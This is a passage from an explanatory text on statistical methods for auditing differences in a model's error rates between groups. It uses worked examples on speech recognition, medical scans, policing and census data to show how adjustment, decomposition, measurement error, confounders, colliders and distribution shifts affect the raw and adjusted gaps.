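The result depends on which cases are paired. In the speech recogniser example, A has 800 clean and 200 noisy recordings, and B has the reverse. If the auditor uses each recording only once, there are 200 clean pairs and 200 noisy pairs. The expected gap is 1.5 points in B's favour, as with standardisation to an equal mix, but the auditor discards 60% of the recordings.

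If the auditor may reuse recordings from A, every recording from B can have a partner. The pairs then have B's mix of noise, and the gap is 1.8 points. This method keeps all of B's data but uses each of A's 200 noisy recordings four times, on average. If those 200 happen to be unusually hard, they will inflate A's error rate in most of the pairs.

Exact matches are rare when a covariate is continuous, such as noise in decibels, so auditors set a maximum difference between matched recordings, called a caliper. A wide caliper leaves some of the original imbalance. If errors rise by 0.5 percentage points per decibel and group B's recordings are still, on average, one decibel noisier than their matches, noise accounts for half a percentage point of the gap that remains after matching. A narrow caliper reduces the imbalance but leaves more recordings unmatched.

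When there are several covariates, an auditor can match cases on the propensity score, which here is the estimated probability that a case comes from group B given its covariates. Two cases with the same score may still differ on any one covariate. For example, an older speaker in a quiet room might be paired with a younger speaker in a noisy one. But if the estimated probabilities are accurate, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups at each score, so they balance across many pairs.

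To compare false positive rates, the auditor matches only cases whose true outcome is negative. Matching can also be used to compare predictions. For example, AWS's Clarify includes the Counterfactual Fliptest, which compares the model's predictions for similar members of two groups.

### Regressing errors on group and covariates

Regression can use all the cases and several covariates at once. The auditor treats each error as the outcome and fits an equation such as

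chance of error = α + γ × group + β × noise

where group is 1 for B and 0 for A. The coefficient γ is the adjusted gap. This is the method of Lord's second statistician.

With noise recorded only as clean or noisy, the recogniser data give a γ of −1.5 points. If every recording comes from a different speaker, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points in B's favour to about 2 points against it. The raw gap of 7.2 points has an interval from 4.4 to 10.0. We can be confident that the recogniser makes more errors on B's recordings overall, but not that it makes fewer errors on them at the same noise level.

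The equation assumes that the gap is the same at every noise level. If it isn't, γ is an average of the gaps in the strata, with each stratum weighted in proportion to its number of recordings times A's share times B's share. A stratum with 500 recordings from each group therefore gets about 25 times as much weight as one with 990 from one group and 10 from the other, although both contain 1,000. The auditor can add a group × noise term to let the gap vary, then average the gaps over a mix of recordings chosen in advance.

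Because an error either happens or doesn't, many analysts use logistic regression instead, as ProPublica did for higher-risk scores. The left side of the equation is then the log-odds of an error, where the odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, and the exponential of γ is an odds ratio. Adjustment can change an odds ratio even if both groups have the same mix of covariates. Suppose half of each group's cases are easy and half are hard. The model's error rates are 10% for A and 50% for B on easy cases, and 50% for A and 90% for B on hard ones. The odds ratio is 9 for easy cases and 9 for hard cases. Overall, the error rates are 30% and 70%, which gives an odds ratio of 5.4. The gap in error rates is 40 percentage points in all three comparisons. An auditor who wants to know how much of a gap a covariate explains should therefore convert the adjusted and unadjusted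 results to percentage points before comparing them.

Test sets often contain many cases from the same person, and a model that misunderstands a speaker once will probably do so again. Suppose each group's 1,000 recordings come from 20 speakers who made 50 each. The usual formula for the resulting loss of precision multiplies the variance of a group's error rate by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of recordings per speaker and ρ is the correlation between errors on two recordings by the same speaker. If ρ is 0.1, the variance is 5.9 times as large, as if each group had supplied only about 170 independent recordings. The confidence interval for the raw gap widens from 4.4–10.0 points to about 0.4–14.0. Ignoring this would repeat the mistake that Senn found in the dining halls, where an analyst counted every student as a separate test of the diet.

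A mixed-effects model deals with repeated cases by giving each speaker an adjustment of their own:

log-odds of error = α + γ × group + β × noise + u

Here u is the same for all of a speaker's recordings. The model assumes that its values follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, and estimates how widely they spread. If many speakers read the same sentences, the auditor can add a similar term for each sentence. For word error rate, the outcome is a count, and the equation becomes

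log of expected errors = log of number of words + α + γ × group + β × noise + u

If the exponential of γ is 1.25, the recogniser makes 25% more errors per word for a speaker from B than for an otherwise similar speaker from A. Several audits of speech recognisers have used regressions of this kind or matching.

### When only one group has cases

Suppose the company adds 100 recordings that B's speakers made beside a busy road, and the recogniser gets 40 of them wrong. Nobody from A recorded there, so the data contain no direct evidence of how well it would recognise A's speakers in those conditions.

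| Method | Effect of the 100 roadside recordings |
|---|---|
| Error rates within strata | B's rate is 40%, A's is blank, and there is no gap to report |
| Conditional demographic disparity | B is 100% of both the errors and the correct transcripts, so the stratum counts as zero disparity |
| Exact matching | The recordings have no partners and drop out |
| Linear regression with a category for roadside | The recordings do not affect the adjusted gap |
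| Linear regression with noise in decibels | The equation extends A's line to noise levels at which A has no recordings |

Conditional demographic disparity is the most misleading of these because it counts a missing comparison as a gap of zero, which pulls the average towards zero. The regression on decibels gives a reasonable answer if errors rise in a straight line with noise, but a reader who sees only the coefficient won't know that part of it depends on that assumption. Matching doesn't need the assumption, but it restricts the comparison, without any indication in the result, to places where both groups made recordings, and so excludes the roadside, where B's speakers fare worst.

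Empty cells soon become common as the auditor adds covariates. Three covariates with five values each produce 125 strata, or 250 cells for two groups. A test set of 2,000 cases would average eight per cell, and if half the cases are truly negative, only about four of those would count towards a false positive rate. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024) identifies this sparsity as an obstacle to conditional measures in general, since they require comparing the groups at every level of the legitimate features.

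If an audit tests every stratum separately, 125 tests at the usual 5% level would show about six significant gaps by chance, even if the model treated both groups identically. Wachter and colleagues advise testing a single stratum only if there was a reason to suspect it before anyone looked at the data, and otherwise combining the strata.

The auditor can also merge strata until each contains enough cases from both groups, but people within a merged stratum may still differ in ways that matter, as they did in ProPublica's wide age bands.

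## When do the raw and adjusted gaps disagree, and by how much?

The raw and adjusted gaps differ because the groups have different mixes of cases, and a formula from demography gives the size of the difference. Evelyn Kitagawa published it in 1955 to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version to study differences in pay.

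### Splitting the raw gap

Take a single stratum, such as noisy recordings. Let a and b be the error rates of groups A and B in that stratum, and let u and v be the shares of A's and B's cases that fall in it. The stratum adds u·a to A's overall error rate and v·b to B's. The difference is

v·b − u·a = (v − u) × (a + b)/2 + (b − a) × (u + v)/2

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the terms in v·a and u·b cancel. Adding up all the strata gives

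raw gap = mix part + rate part

The mix part is the sum of the terms that contain v − u, and it is zero if both groups have the same mix of cases. The rate part is the sum of the terms that contain b − a, and it is zero if the groups have the same error rate in every stratum. The rate part is also an adjusted gap, because it compares the groups at a mix halfway between their own.

For the clean and noisy recordings, counting a gap as positive when B has more errors, the calculation in percentage points is:

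| | A's share | B's share | A's error rate | B's error rate | Mix part | Rate part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.2 | 5% | 4% | −0.6 × 4.5 = −2.7 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Noisy | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20% | 18% | 0.6 × 19 = 11.4 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 8% | 15.2% | 8.7 | −1.5 |

So 7.2 = 8.7 − 1.5. Žliobaitė and colleagues' midpoint rates gave the same split.

For a continuous covariate, Oaxaca and Blinder's version calculates the mix part by multiplying the difference between the groups' averages by the slope of a regression line. In the earlier decibel example, the mix part was 5 points of the 8-point raw gap.

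Economists call the mix part "explained" and the rate part "unexplained". These names describe the arithmetic, not the reason the mixes differ.

### The reference mix

The halfway mix is one of several possible choices. We can also turn A's error rate of 8% into B's 15.2% in two steps, and the order matters. If we change the mix of recordings first and then the error rates on each kind of recording, the overall rate goes from 8% to 17% to 15.2%. If we change the error rates first and then the mix, it goes from 8% to 6.8% to 15.2%.

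| Order of the steps | Mix part | Rate part | Mix used for the adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, then error rates | 9.0 | −1.8 | B's |
| Error rates, then mix | 8.4 | −1.2 | A's |
| Average of the two | 8.7 | −1.5 | Halfway |

In *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, Koh (2026) justifies the average by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds over every order in which the contributors could join.

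The choice of mix can change the sign of the adjusted gap if A has the lower error rate in some strata and B has the lower rate in others. Suppose B's error rate on noisy recordings were 21% instead of 18%. B's error rate would then be one point lower than A's on clean recordings and one point higher on noisy ones. The adjusted gap would be −0.6 points with A's mix, 0.6 with B's and zero with the halfway mix, so an auditor who reported only the zero would miss both differences.

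*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) reports a pattern like this in records of pedestrians stopped by New York police. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people when the estimated risk of carrying a weapon was low, and less often when it was high. An analyst comparing the two groups at equal risk could therefore conclude that police treated either one more harshly, depending on how much weight the analyst gives to each level of risk.

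In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in data on deaths in intensive care. In one set of patients with raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 points higher for men than for women. The researchers estimated how much of this gap came from differences in measurements taken on admission, such as temperature and blood pressure. The estimate was 2.1 points when they used the relation between those measurements and death among women, but −0.7 points when they used the relation among men, as if the men had arrived slightly healthier.

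Quintero and colleagues repeated the comparison in 139 subsets of the patients. With linear regression, the choice of reference group changed the sign of the mix part or the rate part in 27 subsets. With TabPFN, a neural network pretrained for tables of data, it did so in 76. Most of these reversals could be due to chance, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. Even the 3.5-point gap between men and women could be due to chance. But they also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data. They advise analysts to report the results for both reference groups rather than average them, because an average conceals any disagreement.

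### When adjustment changes the gap

With two strata, the mix part is a single product:

raw gap − adjusted gap = difference in noisy share × difference in error rate between noisy and clean recordings

Here the error rates are averages for the two groups, and the adjusted gap uses the halfway mix. The noisy share is 60 points higher for B, and noise raises the error rate by 14.5 points, so their product is 0.6 × 14.5 = 8.7 points.

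The raw and adjusted gaps disagree only if the covariate differs between the groups and also predicts errors within them. If 70% of each group's recordings were noisy, adjusting for noise would change nothing, however badly noise affected the recogniser. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* makes the same point about poverty. Race may strongly predict who is poor in a given year, but a country's racial composition changes little from year to year, so it explains little of the change in the poverty rate.

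With three or more strata, the raw and adjusted gaps can agree even when both conditions hold. Suppose error rates are 5% in quiet recordings, 10% in moderate noise and 15% in loud noise, for both groups. If all of A's recordings have moderate noise, while half of B's are quiet and half are loud, both groups have an overall error rate of 10%, so the raw and adjusted gaps are both zero.

If the mix part has the same sign as the raw gap, adjustment shrinks the gap when the mix part is smaller than the raw gap and reverses it when the mix part is larger. If the mix part has the opposite sign, adjustment widens the gap. When the groups' error rates are close within each stratum, even a modest difference in mix can cause a reversal. With the error rates in the recording example, if 20% of A's recordings are noisy, B has the higher overall error rate when more than 29% of its recordings are noisy.

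### Noisily measured covariates

So far the auditor has known which recordings were noisy. In practice, a program usually estimates the noise and sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose it randomly mislabels 10% of the clean recordings as noisy and 10% of the noisy ones as clean.

| | A's error rate | B's error rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually clean | 5% | 4% | −1.0 |
| Actually noisy | 20% | 18% | −2.0 |
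| Labelled clean | 5.4% | 8.3% | +2.9 |
| Labelled noisy | 15.4% | 17.6% | +2.2 |

The recogniser has a lower error rate for B than for A in both clean and noisy recordings, but an auditor who relied on the labels would find a higher error rate for B under both labels. This happens because recordings with the same label are noisy more often in B than in A. Of the 260 recordings from B labelled "clean", 80 are noisy, compared with 20 of the 740 from A. Adjusting for the labels therefore removes only part of the difference in noise, and the remaining difference makes the recogniser appear worse for B.

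For a continuous covariate, the damage depends on its reliability, the share of its variation within a group that is real. Khani and Liang give the standard result for a single feature, which is that random measurement error multiplies the slope of the regression line by the reliability. Suppose each decibel of noise actually adds 0.8 points to the error rate, B's recordings are 10 decibels noisier and the raw gap is 8 points. Noise accounts for the whole gap. With a reliability of 0.75, however, the estimated slope is 0.6, and the auditor reports an adjusted gap of 2 points. In general,

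gap wrongly left over = (1 − reliability) × true slope × covariate gap

Collecting more recordings does not reduce this error, but measuring the noise better does.

Prost, Awasthi and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates*, worked out how large the error could be. In one of their examples, an auditor compares a toxic-comment detector's performance on comments about different demographic groups, among comments on the same topic, and relies on another model to guess the topic. The guesses have a precision, the share of comments assigned to a topic that really belong to it, and a recall, the share of comments on the topic that the guesses find. If both are at least 1 − γ in each group, the measured gap is within 2γ of the true one.

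Because this guarantee covers the worst case, it is often too loose to be useful. With precision and recall of 95%, it allows an error of 10 points, more than the raw gap in the recording example. The noise labels are equally accurate for both groups, but few recordings in A are noisy, so the labels' precision for noisy recordings is only 69% in A, compared with 97% in B. This raises the bound to 62 points, though the actual error is 4.2. Prost and colleagues derive tighter bounds for cases where precision and recall are similar across the groups and the mistakes relate to the outcome in similar ways. An auditor would need a sample with correct labels to check either condition.

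### Little overlap

When the groups share few covariate values, a regression has to extend one group's line beyond its cases, as it did for the roadside recordings. The adjusted gap can then depend on the line's shape. Suppose A's recordings have 40 to 50 decibels of background noise and B's have 60 to 70. A's error rate rises from 4% at 40 decibels to 6% at 50, and B's is 10% at 65. To compare the groups at 65 decibels, the auditor has to predict A's error rate.

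| Assumption about A | A's predicted error rate at 65 decibels | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Errors rise by 2 points every 10 decibels | 9% | +1 |
| Errors rise by half every 10 decibels | 11% | −1 |
| Errors stay level beyond the last recording | 6% | +4 |

Between 40 and 50 decibels, the straight line and the curve differ by at most about a tenth of a point, so even many recordings from A would hardly distinguish them. A model made of decision trees typically predicts the level line beyond its data. A flexible model can follow a curve where there are cases, but it has no information about A's speakers in places where none of them recorded.

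*Estimating Racial Disparities in Emergency General Surgery* (2022) separates two sources of error in regression adjustment. Sampling error grows as the comparison mix moves away from a group's own mix, but shrinks with more data. Error from a wrong equation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, can remain large however much data there is. A regression program's confidence interval covers only the sampling error, so an auditor with many cases and little overlap could report a precise but wrong answer.

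Auditors can fit several plausible equations and check whether the gap changes, or restrict the comparison to noise levels that both groups share, as matching does. In this example the groups have no noise levels in common, so an adjusted gap would depend entirely on assumptions.

### Odds ratios

In the earlier example, both groups had the same mix of easy and hard cases, so overlap is not a problem. Even so, the odds ratio was 9 in each stratum but only 5.4 overall. The table repeats that example and adds a version in which more of B's cases are hard.

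| | A's error rate | A's odds | B's error rate | B's odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 10% | 0.11 | 50% | 1 | 9 |
| Hard cases | 50% | 1 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| All, half of each group's cases hard | 30% | 0.43 | 70% | 2.33 | 5.4 |
| All, 50% of A's and 73.5% of B's hard | 30% | 0.43 | 79.4% | 3.85 | 9 |

Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. The geometric mean of A's two odds is 0.33 and that of B's is 3, nine times as large. But the overall odds are calculated from each group's average error rate, which gives 0.43 for A and 2.33 for B, a ratio of 5.4. Mixing easy and hard cases has brought both odds closer to 1 and therefore closer to each other. A reader who saw the ratio rise from 5.4 to 9 on adjustment could easily mistake this for evidence that the covariate had been hiding part of the disparity.

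In the last row, by contrast, the difficulty of the cases explains 9.4 percentage points of the gap, which falls from 49.4 points to 40 after adjustment. The odds ratio is 9 with or without adjustment because the effect of the different mixes and the effect of averaging happen to cancel. Someone who looked only at the odds ratio could wrongly conclude that difficulty explains none of the gap.

The distortion is much smaller when errors are rare. If A's error rates are 1% on easy cases and 10% on hard ones, and B's odds of error are twice A's on both, the odds ratio for an equal mix is 1.93 instead of 2. At higher error rates, converting to percentage points, as recommended earlier, avoids the distortion. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an audit of software for approving medical treatment in advance. The auditors used logistic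 regressions but judged the adjusted differences in error rates in percentage points, with a tolerance of 5 points either way.

### Covariates that nobody recorded

An auditor can adjust only for recorded features, and adjusting for another feature might change the conclusion again. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, prove that there is no limit to how many times this can happen. In their example, one option succeeds 80% of the time and another 60%. When they split the cases by one factor, the second option does better in both strata. After a further split, the first option does better in all four strata, and after one more, the second option does better in all eight. They constructed these numbers as an illustration, so the example doesn't show how common repeated reversals are.

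Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result. Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues used this approach in 1959 to answer the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had suggested that genes might cause both smoking and lung cancer. They showed that a yes-or-no factor could account for the association only if it was far more common among smokers and greatly raised the risk of cancer.

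Kitagawa's formula gives one version of the test. If an unrecorded yes-or-no factor accounts for the whole gap, the rate part is zero, so

raw gap = difference in the factor's share × difference in error rate with and without it

Ding and VanderWeele (2014) point out in *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* that for a factor to explain the whole gap, both differences must be at least as large as the gap, and the larger must be at least the square root of the gap. If the company had never recorded noise, an unrecorded factor could erase its 7.2-point gap only if one difference were at least 27 points, since the square root of 0.072 is about 0.27. For example, a factor 30 points more common in B would have to raise the error rate by 24 points. If the product of the two differences were larger than 7.2 points, adjusting for the factor would reverse the gap. These conditions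 are weaker for a factor with three or more values.

A version based on ratios works for a factor with any number of values, or for several factors at once. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, use two measures of a factor's strength. Let g be how many times more common any value of the factor is in B than in A, at most. Let h be how many times higher the error rate is at one value of the factor than at another within the same group, at most. Adjusting for the factor can divide the ratio of the groups' error rates by no more than

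g × h ÷ (g + h − 1)

The recogniser's error rate is 15.2 ÷ 8 = 1.9 times as high for B. To bring this ratio down to 1, at least one of g and h would have to be 1.9 + √(1.9 × 0.9) = 3.2 or more. Noisy recordings are 4 times as common in B, and noise multiplies the error rate by up to 4.5, so the formula gives 4 × 4.5 ÷ 7.5 = 2.4, which is more than the 1.9 needed. An auditor who guessed these strengths without measuring noise would conclude that the adjusted ratio could be as low as 1.9 ÷ 2.4 = 0.79. The adjusted ratio for an equal mix of clean and noisy recordings is 11 ÷ 12.5 = 0.88.

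The auditor should apply the same test to the confidence interval. In an example by Ding and VanderWeele, the observed ratio is 2.1, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.1. A factor with strengths of 2.5 and 3.5 could reduce the estimate to 1.2, still above 1, but the interval would then begin at 0.8. The formula requires no assumptions about the factor, but judging that an unrecorded factor of a certain strength is implausible does require them.

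Researchers have tried to use the variables they did record to justify how strong a hidden factor they assume. Jung and colleagues estimated that the odds of being frisked by New York police were about twice as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white pedestrians with the same risk of carrying a weapon. The disparity remained when they allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds that the officer would find a weapon. To check that tripling was large enough, they simulated a version of the data, deleted 20 variables describing why officers made each stop, and found that their range of estimates still contained the true disparities.

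Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, found a gap that was less robust to hidden factors. They studied who received Paxlovid, a drug for COVID-19, among patients who would have died without it. Their bounds were uninformative with no limit on the strength of hidden factors, so they limited the ratio between the chances of treatment for patients who would have died and patients who would have survived, when their records looked alike. The bounds showed a lower treatment rate for Black patients than for white patients as long as this ratio was no more than 1.11, and a lower rate for Black patients than for Asian patients up to 1.21. The ratio for diabetes, a known risk factor that doctors could see, was 1.09. A hidden factor only slightly more influential than diabetes could therefore account for the difference between Black and white patients.

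Those audits examined human decisions. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) calculated how much wrong labels and missing people could distort an audit of a model's error rates when covariates are unavailable. They trained a model on census income data to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of the population was missing, the true gap could be the maximum possible.

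Such a small amount of bad data can do this because a worst-case calculation assumes that all of it falls where it does the most harm. If group B's truly positive cases make up only 4% of a test set, wrong labels on 5% of the set could affect every one of them. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so concentrated, and auditors who know something about how the mistakes arose can narrow the bounds. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with as few assumptions as possible and then add more, so they can see which assumption produces a reassuring result.

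## Which causal assumptions decide between the two gaps?

Whether an auditor should adjust for a covariate depends on how it is connected to the groups and to the model's errors. Different connections can produce the same table of error rates, so the auditor cannot use a formula to make this decision.

### Mediators

Suppose a model looks for tumours in medical scans. Patients from group B reach hospital later than patients from group A, because fewer of them have insurance. Their tumours have had longer to grow, and large tumours are easier to see.

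| | Group A: share of tumours | Group A: missed | Group B: share of tumours | Group B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 30% | 20% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 10% | 80% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 20% | 100% | 16.6% |

Tumour size is a mediator, because being in group B leads to later diagnosis and so to larger tumours. The raw gap compares how often the model misses tumours among the patients who actually arrive, and it is 3.4 points in B's favour. The adjusted gap compares how often the model misses tumours of the same size in the two groups. With an equal mix of sizes, it misses 23.5% of B's tumours and 20% of A's, a gap of 3.5 points against B.

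A hospital that wants to know how many tumours it will miss needs the raw rates. The developer needs the adjusted gap, because it points to a fault that better training data might fix. Counting B's lower raw rate as an advantage would be perverse, since it results from late diagnosis of B's patients.

### Common causes

Annotators sometimes judge people's skin tone from the same photographs that a model classifies. Suppose 500 photographs show people with lighter skin and 500 show people with darker skin, and a fifth of each group are underexposed. The model gets 20% of the underexposed photographs wrong and 5% of the others, whatever the person's skin tone. The annotators label skin tone correctly in every well-exposed photograph, but label half of the lighter-skinned people in underexposed photographs as darker.

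The error rate is then 6.7% for people labelled lighter and 9.1% for people labelled darker. Poor exposure causes both the errors and some of the "darker" labels, so it is a confounder. The raw gap measures only how errors differ between the two labels. The auditor wants to know whether the model does worse on darker skin, and adjusting for exposure gives the correct gap of zero. If cameras also underexpose darker skin more often, exposure is a mediator as well, and the same adjustment would hide a real disadvantage.

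A covariate's role can also depend on when it was measured. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* describes this for socioeconomic status. A family's status when a child is born may confound a comparison between races, because history linked race to wealth. The same child's income as an adult is more plausibly a mediator, since race may have affected their schooling and jobs. An auditor who has only a column headed "income" may therefore be adjusting partly for a confounder and partly for a mediator.

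### Colliders and selection

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 100 of 1,000 recordings wrong in each of two groups, A and B. Speakers from A report half of the errors, while speakers from B report a fifth. The company builds a test set from the reported errors and adds 45 correctly transcribed recordings from each group. In this test set, A has 50 errors in 95 recordings (53%) and B has 20 in 65 (31%), although the recogniser's error rate on the original recordings was 10% for both groups.

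Inclusion in the test set is a collider, because it depends on both the speaker's group and whether the recogniser made an error. The raw gap in this test set mostly reflects how readily each group complains. The company could correct the gap by counting each error from A twice, each error from B five times and each correct transcript 20 times, but only if it knew the reporting rates.

Adjusting for a collider can also create a false gap in a complete dataset. If the company tested all 2,000 recordings but compared the groups only among those without a complaint, the error rate would be 5.3% for A and 8.2% for B. This time the false gap runs against B. The adjusted figures measure how common errors are among recordings nobody complained about, which is a strange thing to ask about the recogniser.

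Selection can also distort the model itself. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of the records of people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of the records of people with it in one group and 25% in the other. For people whose true chance of the outcome is 50%, the chance in the remaining records appears to be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8) = 38% in the first group and 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.8) = 24% in the second. A model that fits these records perfectly will underestimate everyone's chance of the outcome, especially in the second group. An auditor who tests the model on the same records will find its scores accurate.

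### Proxies

A covariate may also predict which group people belong to without affecting the errors. Suppose a recogniser gets 20% of B's recordings and 10% of A's wrong, and 90% of B's speakers but only 10% of A's live in the north of a city. Where someone lives doesn't affect the recogniser's errors. The gap is 10 points in the north, in the south and overall, so the raw and adjusted gaps measure the same thing. But the adjusted estimate is less precise. With groups of equal size, its confidence interval from a regression would be about 1.7 times as wide.

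The harm is greater if some group labels are wrong. Suppose the company recorded the wrong group for a fifth of the speakers in each group. The raw gap falls to 6 points, since each recorded group contains some speakers from the other. Adjusting for neighbourhood reduces it further, to 2.8 points. Among people in the north who are recorded as A, 69% belong to B, so the auditor is largely comparing B with itself there. An auditor who didn't know about the labelling errors could easily conclude that neighbourhood explained half of the disparity.

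### Four ways in which groups can differ

Auditors can also adjust for all of the model's input features, or for its score. Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when this removes a gap in performance. Each diagram contains the input features, the true outcome and the group. In some diagrams the features cause the outcome, as smoking causes lung disease, while in others the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

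| Difference between the groups | What differs | What stays the same | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of features is | The chance of the outcome, given the features | One group smokes more, but smoking is equally harmful in both |
| Outcome shift | The chance of the outcome, given the features | How common each set of features is | Both groups smoke equally, but one breathes dirtier air, which the model cannot see |
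| Label shift | How common the outcome is | The features of people with the same outcome | A disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms |
| Presentation shift | The features of people with the same outcome | How common the outcome is | An equally common rash looks different on darker skin |

Two further diagrams, which they call complex shifts, combine covariate shift with outcome shift and label shift with presentation shift.

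The best possible predictor, which statisticians call Bayes-optimal, gives each person the true chance of the outcome among people with the same inputs. It still makes mistakes, because people with the same inputs can have different outcomes. It errs most often where the chance is close to 50%, and groups usually differ in how many such people they contain.

The earlier example of a court with accurate risk estimates was a case of covariate shift. The court's decisions were wrong for 30% of defendants in group A and 24% in group B. No other rule using the same information would make fewer errors in either group. Pfohl and colleagues find that none of their diagrams guarantees equal performance for the best predictor, whether or not it uses group membership. Perfectly representative data and unlimited training examples would not change this.

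### When does a control variable explain the gap?

Pfohl and colleagues say that a variable explains a performance gap if the groups would perform equally once they had the same distribution of that variable. The table gives their results for three choices of control variable. "No" means that the diagram does not guarantee that the variable explains the gap.

| Difference between the groups | Model | Features | True outcome | Score |
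|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Best predictor, with or without group | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covariate shift | Any other model that ignores group | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | Any model that ignores group | No | Yes | No |
| Label shift | Best predictor that uses group | No | No | Yes |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Any model that ignores group | No | No | No |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | Best predictor that uses group | No | No | Yes |
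| Any of these | Any other model that uses group | No | No | No |

Under covariate shift, people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. A model that ignores group also gives them the same score, so its error rate on them is the same in both groups. The overall error-rate gap for any such model, accurate or not, therefore comes from differences in the groups' features.

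Under label shift, people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in both groups. Any model that ignores group therefore gives them the same distribution of scores, and has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both groups. Adding group membership to the model can make its predictions more accurate while creating a gap in these rates, as Kelley's formula did for exam scores.

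The score explains the gap for the best predictor that uses group membership because that predictor is calibrated within groups. At any threshold, people with the same score therefore have the same error rate in each group. The gap comes only from differences in how many people in each group get each score.

An auditor has to know which diagram applies before interpreting the result. If a gap remains after adjusting for features, the model may have a fault, or the groups may differ in something the features don't measure, such as the dirtier air in the table.

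### Reweighting the population

To test whether a variable explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with a reweighted version of the whole population. They first estimate the chance that a case with a given value of the control variable belongs to the group. They use this chance as the case's weight, which gives the population the group's mix of the control variable. Then

M = weighted average performance of the whole population

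T = the group's own average performance − M

They write T with a subscript for the group. If the control variable explains the gap, T should be zero apart from chance.

In the original recogniser example, the two groups together have 1,000 clean recordings with 48 errors and 1,000 noisy ones with 184. A clean recording has a 0.2 chance of belonging to B and a noisy one has a 0.8 chance, so

M for B = (0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 184) ÷ (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1,000) = 15.7%

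B's actual error rate is 15.2%, so its T is about −0.5 points. For A, M is 7.5% and T is about +0.5 points. At the same noise levels, B therefore does slightly better than the whole population, and A does slightly worse.

These numbers are smaller than the adjusted gap of 1.5 points because each group is part of the population it is compared with. This shrinks the difference most where a group supplies most of the cases. All the roadside recordings came from B, so the population's error rate on them is B's own, and they contribute nothing to the difference.

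The method does have the practical advantage that its weights always lie between 0 and 1. The common alternative, dividing by the chance of belonging to a group, can give a few unusual cases enormous weight. But when the groups barely overlap, T will be close to zero no matter how differently the model treats them. Pfohl and colleagues note that a model can then also predict people's group from their features, so removing the group column changes little.

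### Simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked their table by simulating 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases for each diagram. They trained models made of decision trees with and without group membership as an input, and a separate model for each group.

The results generally matched the theory. For models that ignored group, controlling for the features removed the difference in average performance only under covariate shift or when the groups' features barely overlapped. Controlling for the true outcome removed it only under label shift, and only when the model ignored group. Using group membership generally improved predictions in the other settings, but it often lowered the false positive rate and raised the false negative rate, or the reverse.

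They then used US Census Bureau survey records of Californians, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, from features such as education, occupation and hours worked. Half of the white people in the data earned more than that, compared with a fifth of the Hispanic people. The other task was to predict whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

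In the income data, the features explained much of the difference in performance between each group and the population, and adding race or ethnicity to the model improved its predictions only slightly, so the differences look more like covariate shift. In the insurance data, the features generally did not explain the differences, and adding race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Race and ethnicity therefore seem to provide information about who enrols that the other features do not.

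Calibration errors were small in both tasks, but without race and ethnicity as a feature, the insurance model's scores had somewhat different meanings for nearly all the groups. The income model had this problem for the smallest group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity did not fix it, but training a separate model for that group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have had too few examples from the group to fit it well.

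### A poor model can pass

Pfohl and colleagues warn that their controlled tests can be misleading for poor models. Suppose the court replaced its accurate risk estimates with a rule predicting that nobody will reoffend. The rule would misclassify 40% of defendants in A and 28% in B. Yet among people with the same risk, it would be wrong equally often in both groups, so T would be zero.

In a less obvious version, which could easily occur in practice, a company trains its recogniser almost entirely on clean recordings. This would do the most harm to B, whose recordings are mostly noisy. Controlling for noise would show no gap, because the recogniser would fail just as badly on A's few noisy recordings as on B's. The company could have avoided much of the raw gap with better training data, but anyone relying on the test would attribute all of it to noise.

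Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. The bank that judged applicants by postcode alone had calibrated scores, and it would pass.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore advise auditors to report controlled results alongside the usual error rates for each group. They do not separate errors that a better model could avoid from errors that even the best predictor would make, and leave that to future work. A partial check is to train another model with more of B's noisy recordings and see whether B's error rate falls.

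### Splitting an error-rate gap by cause

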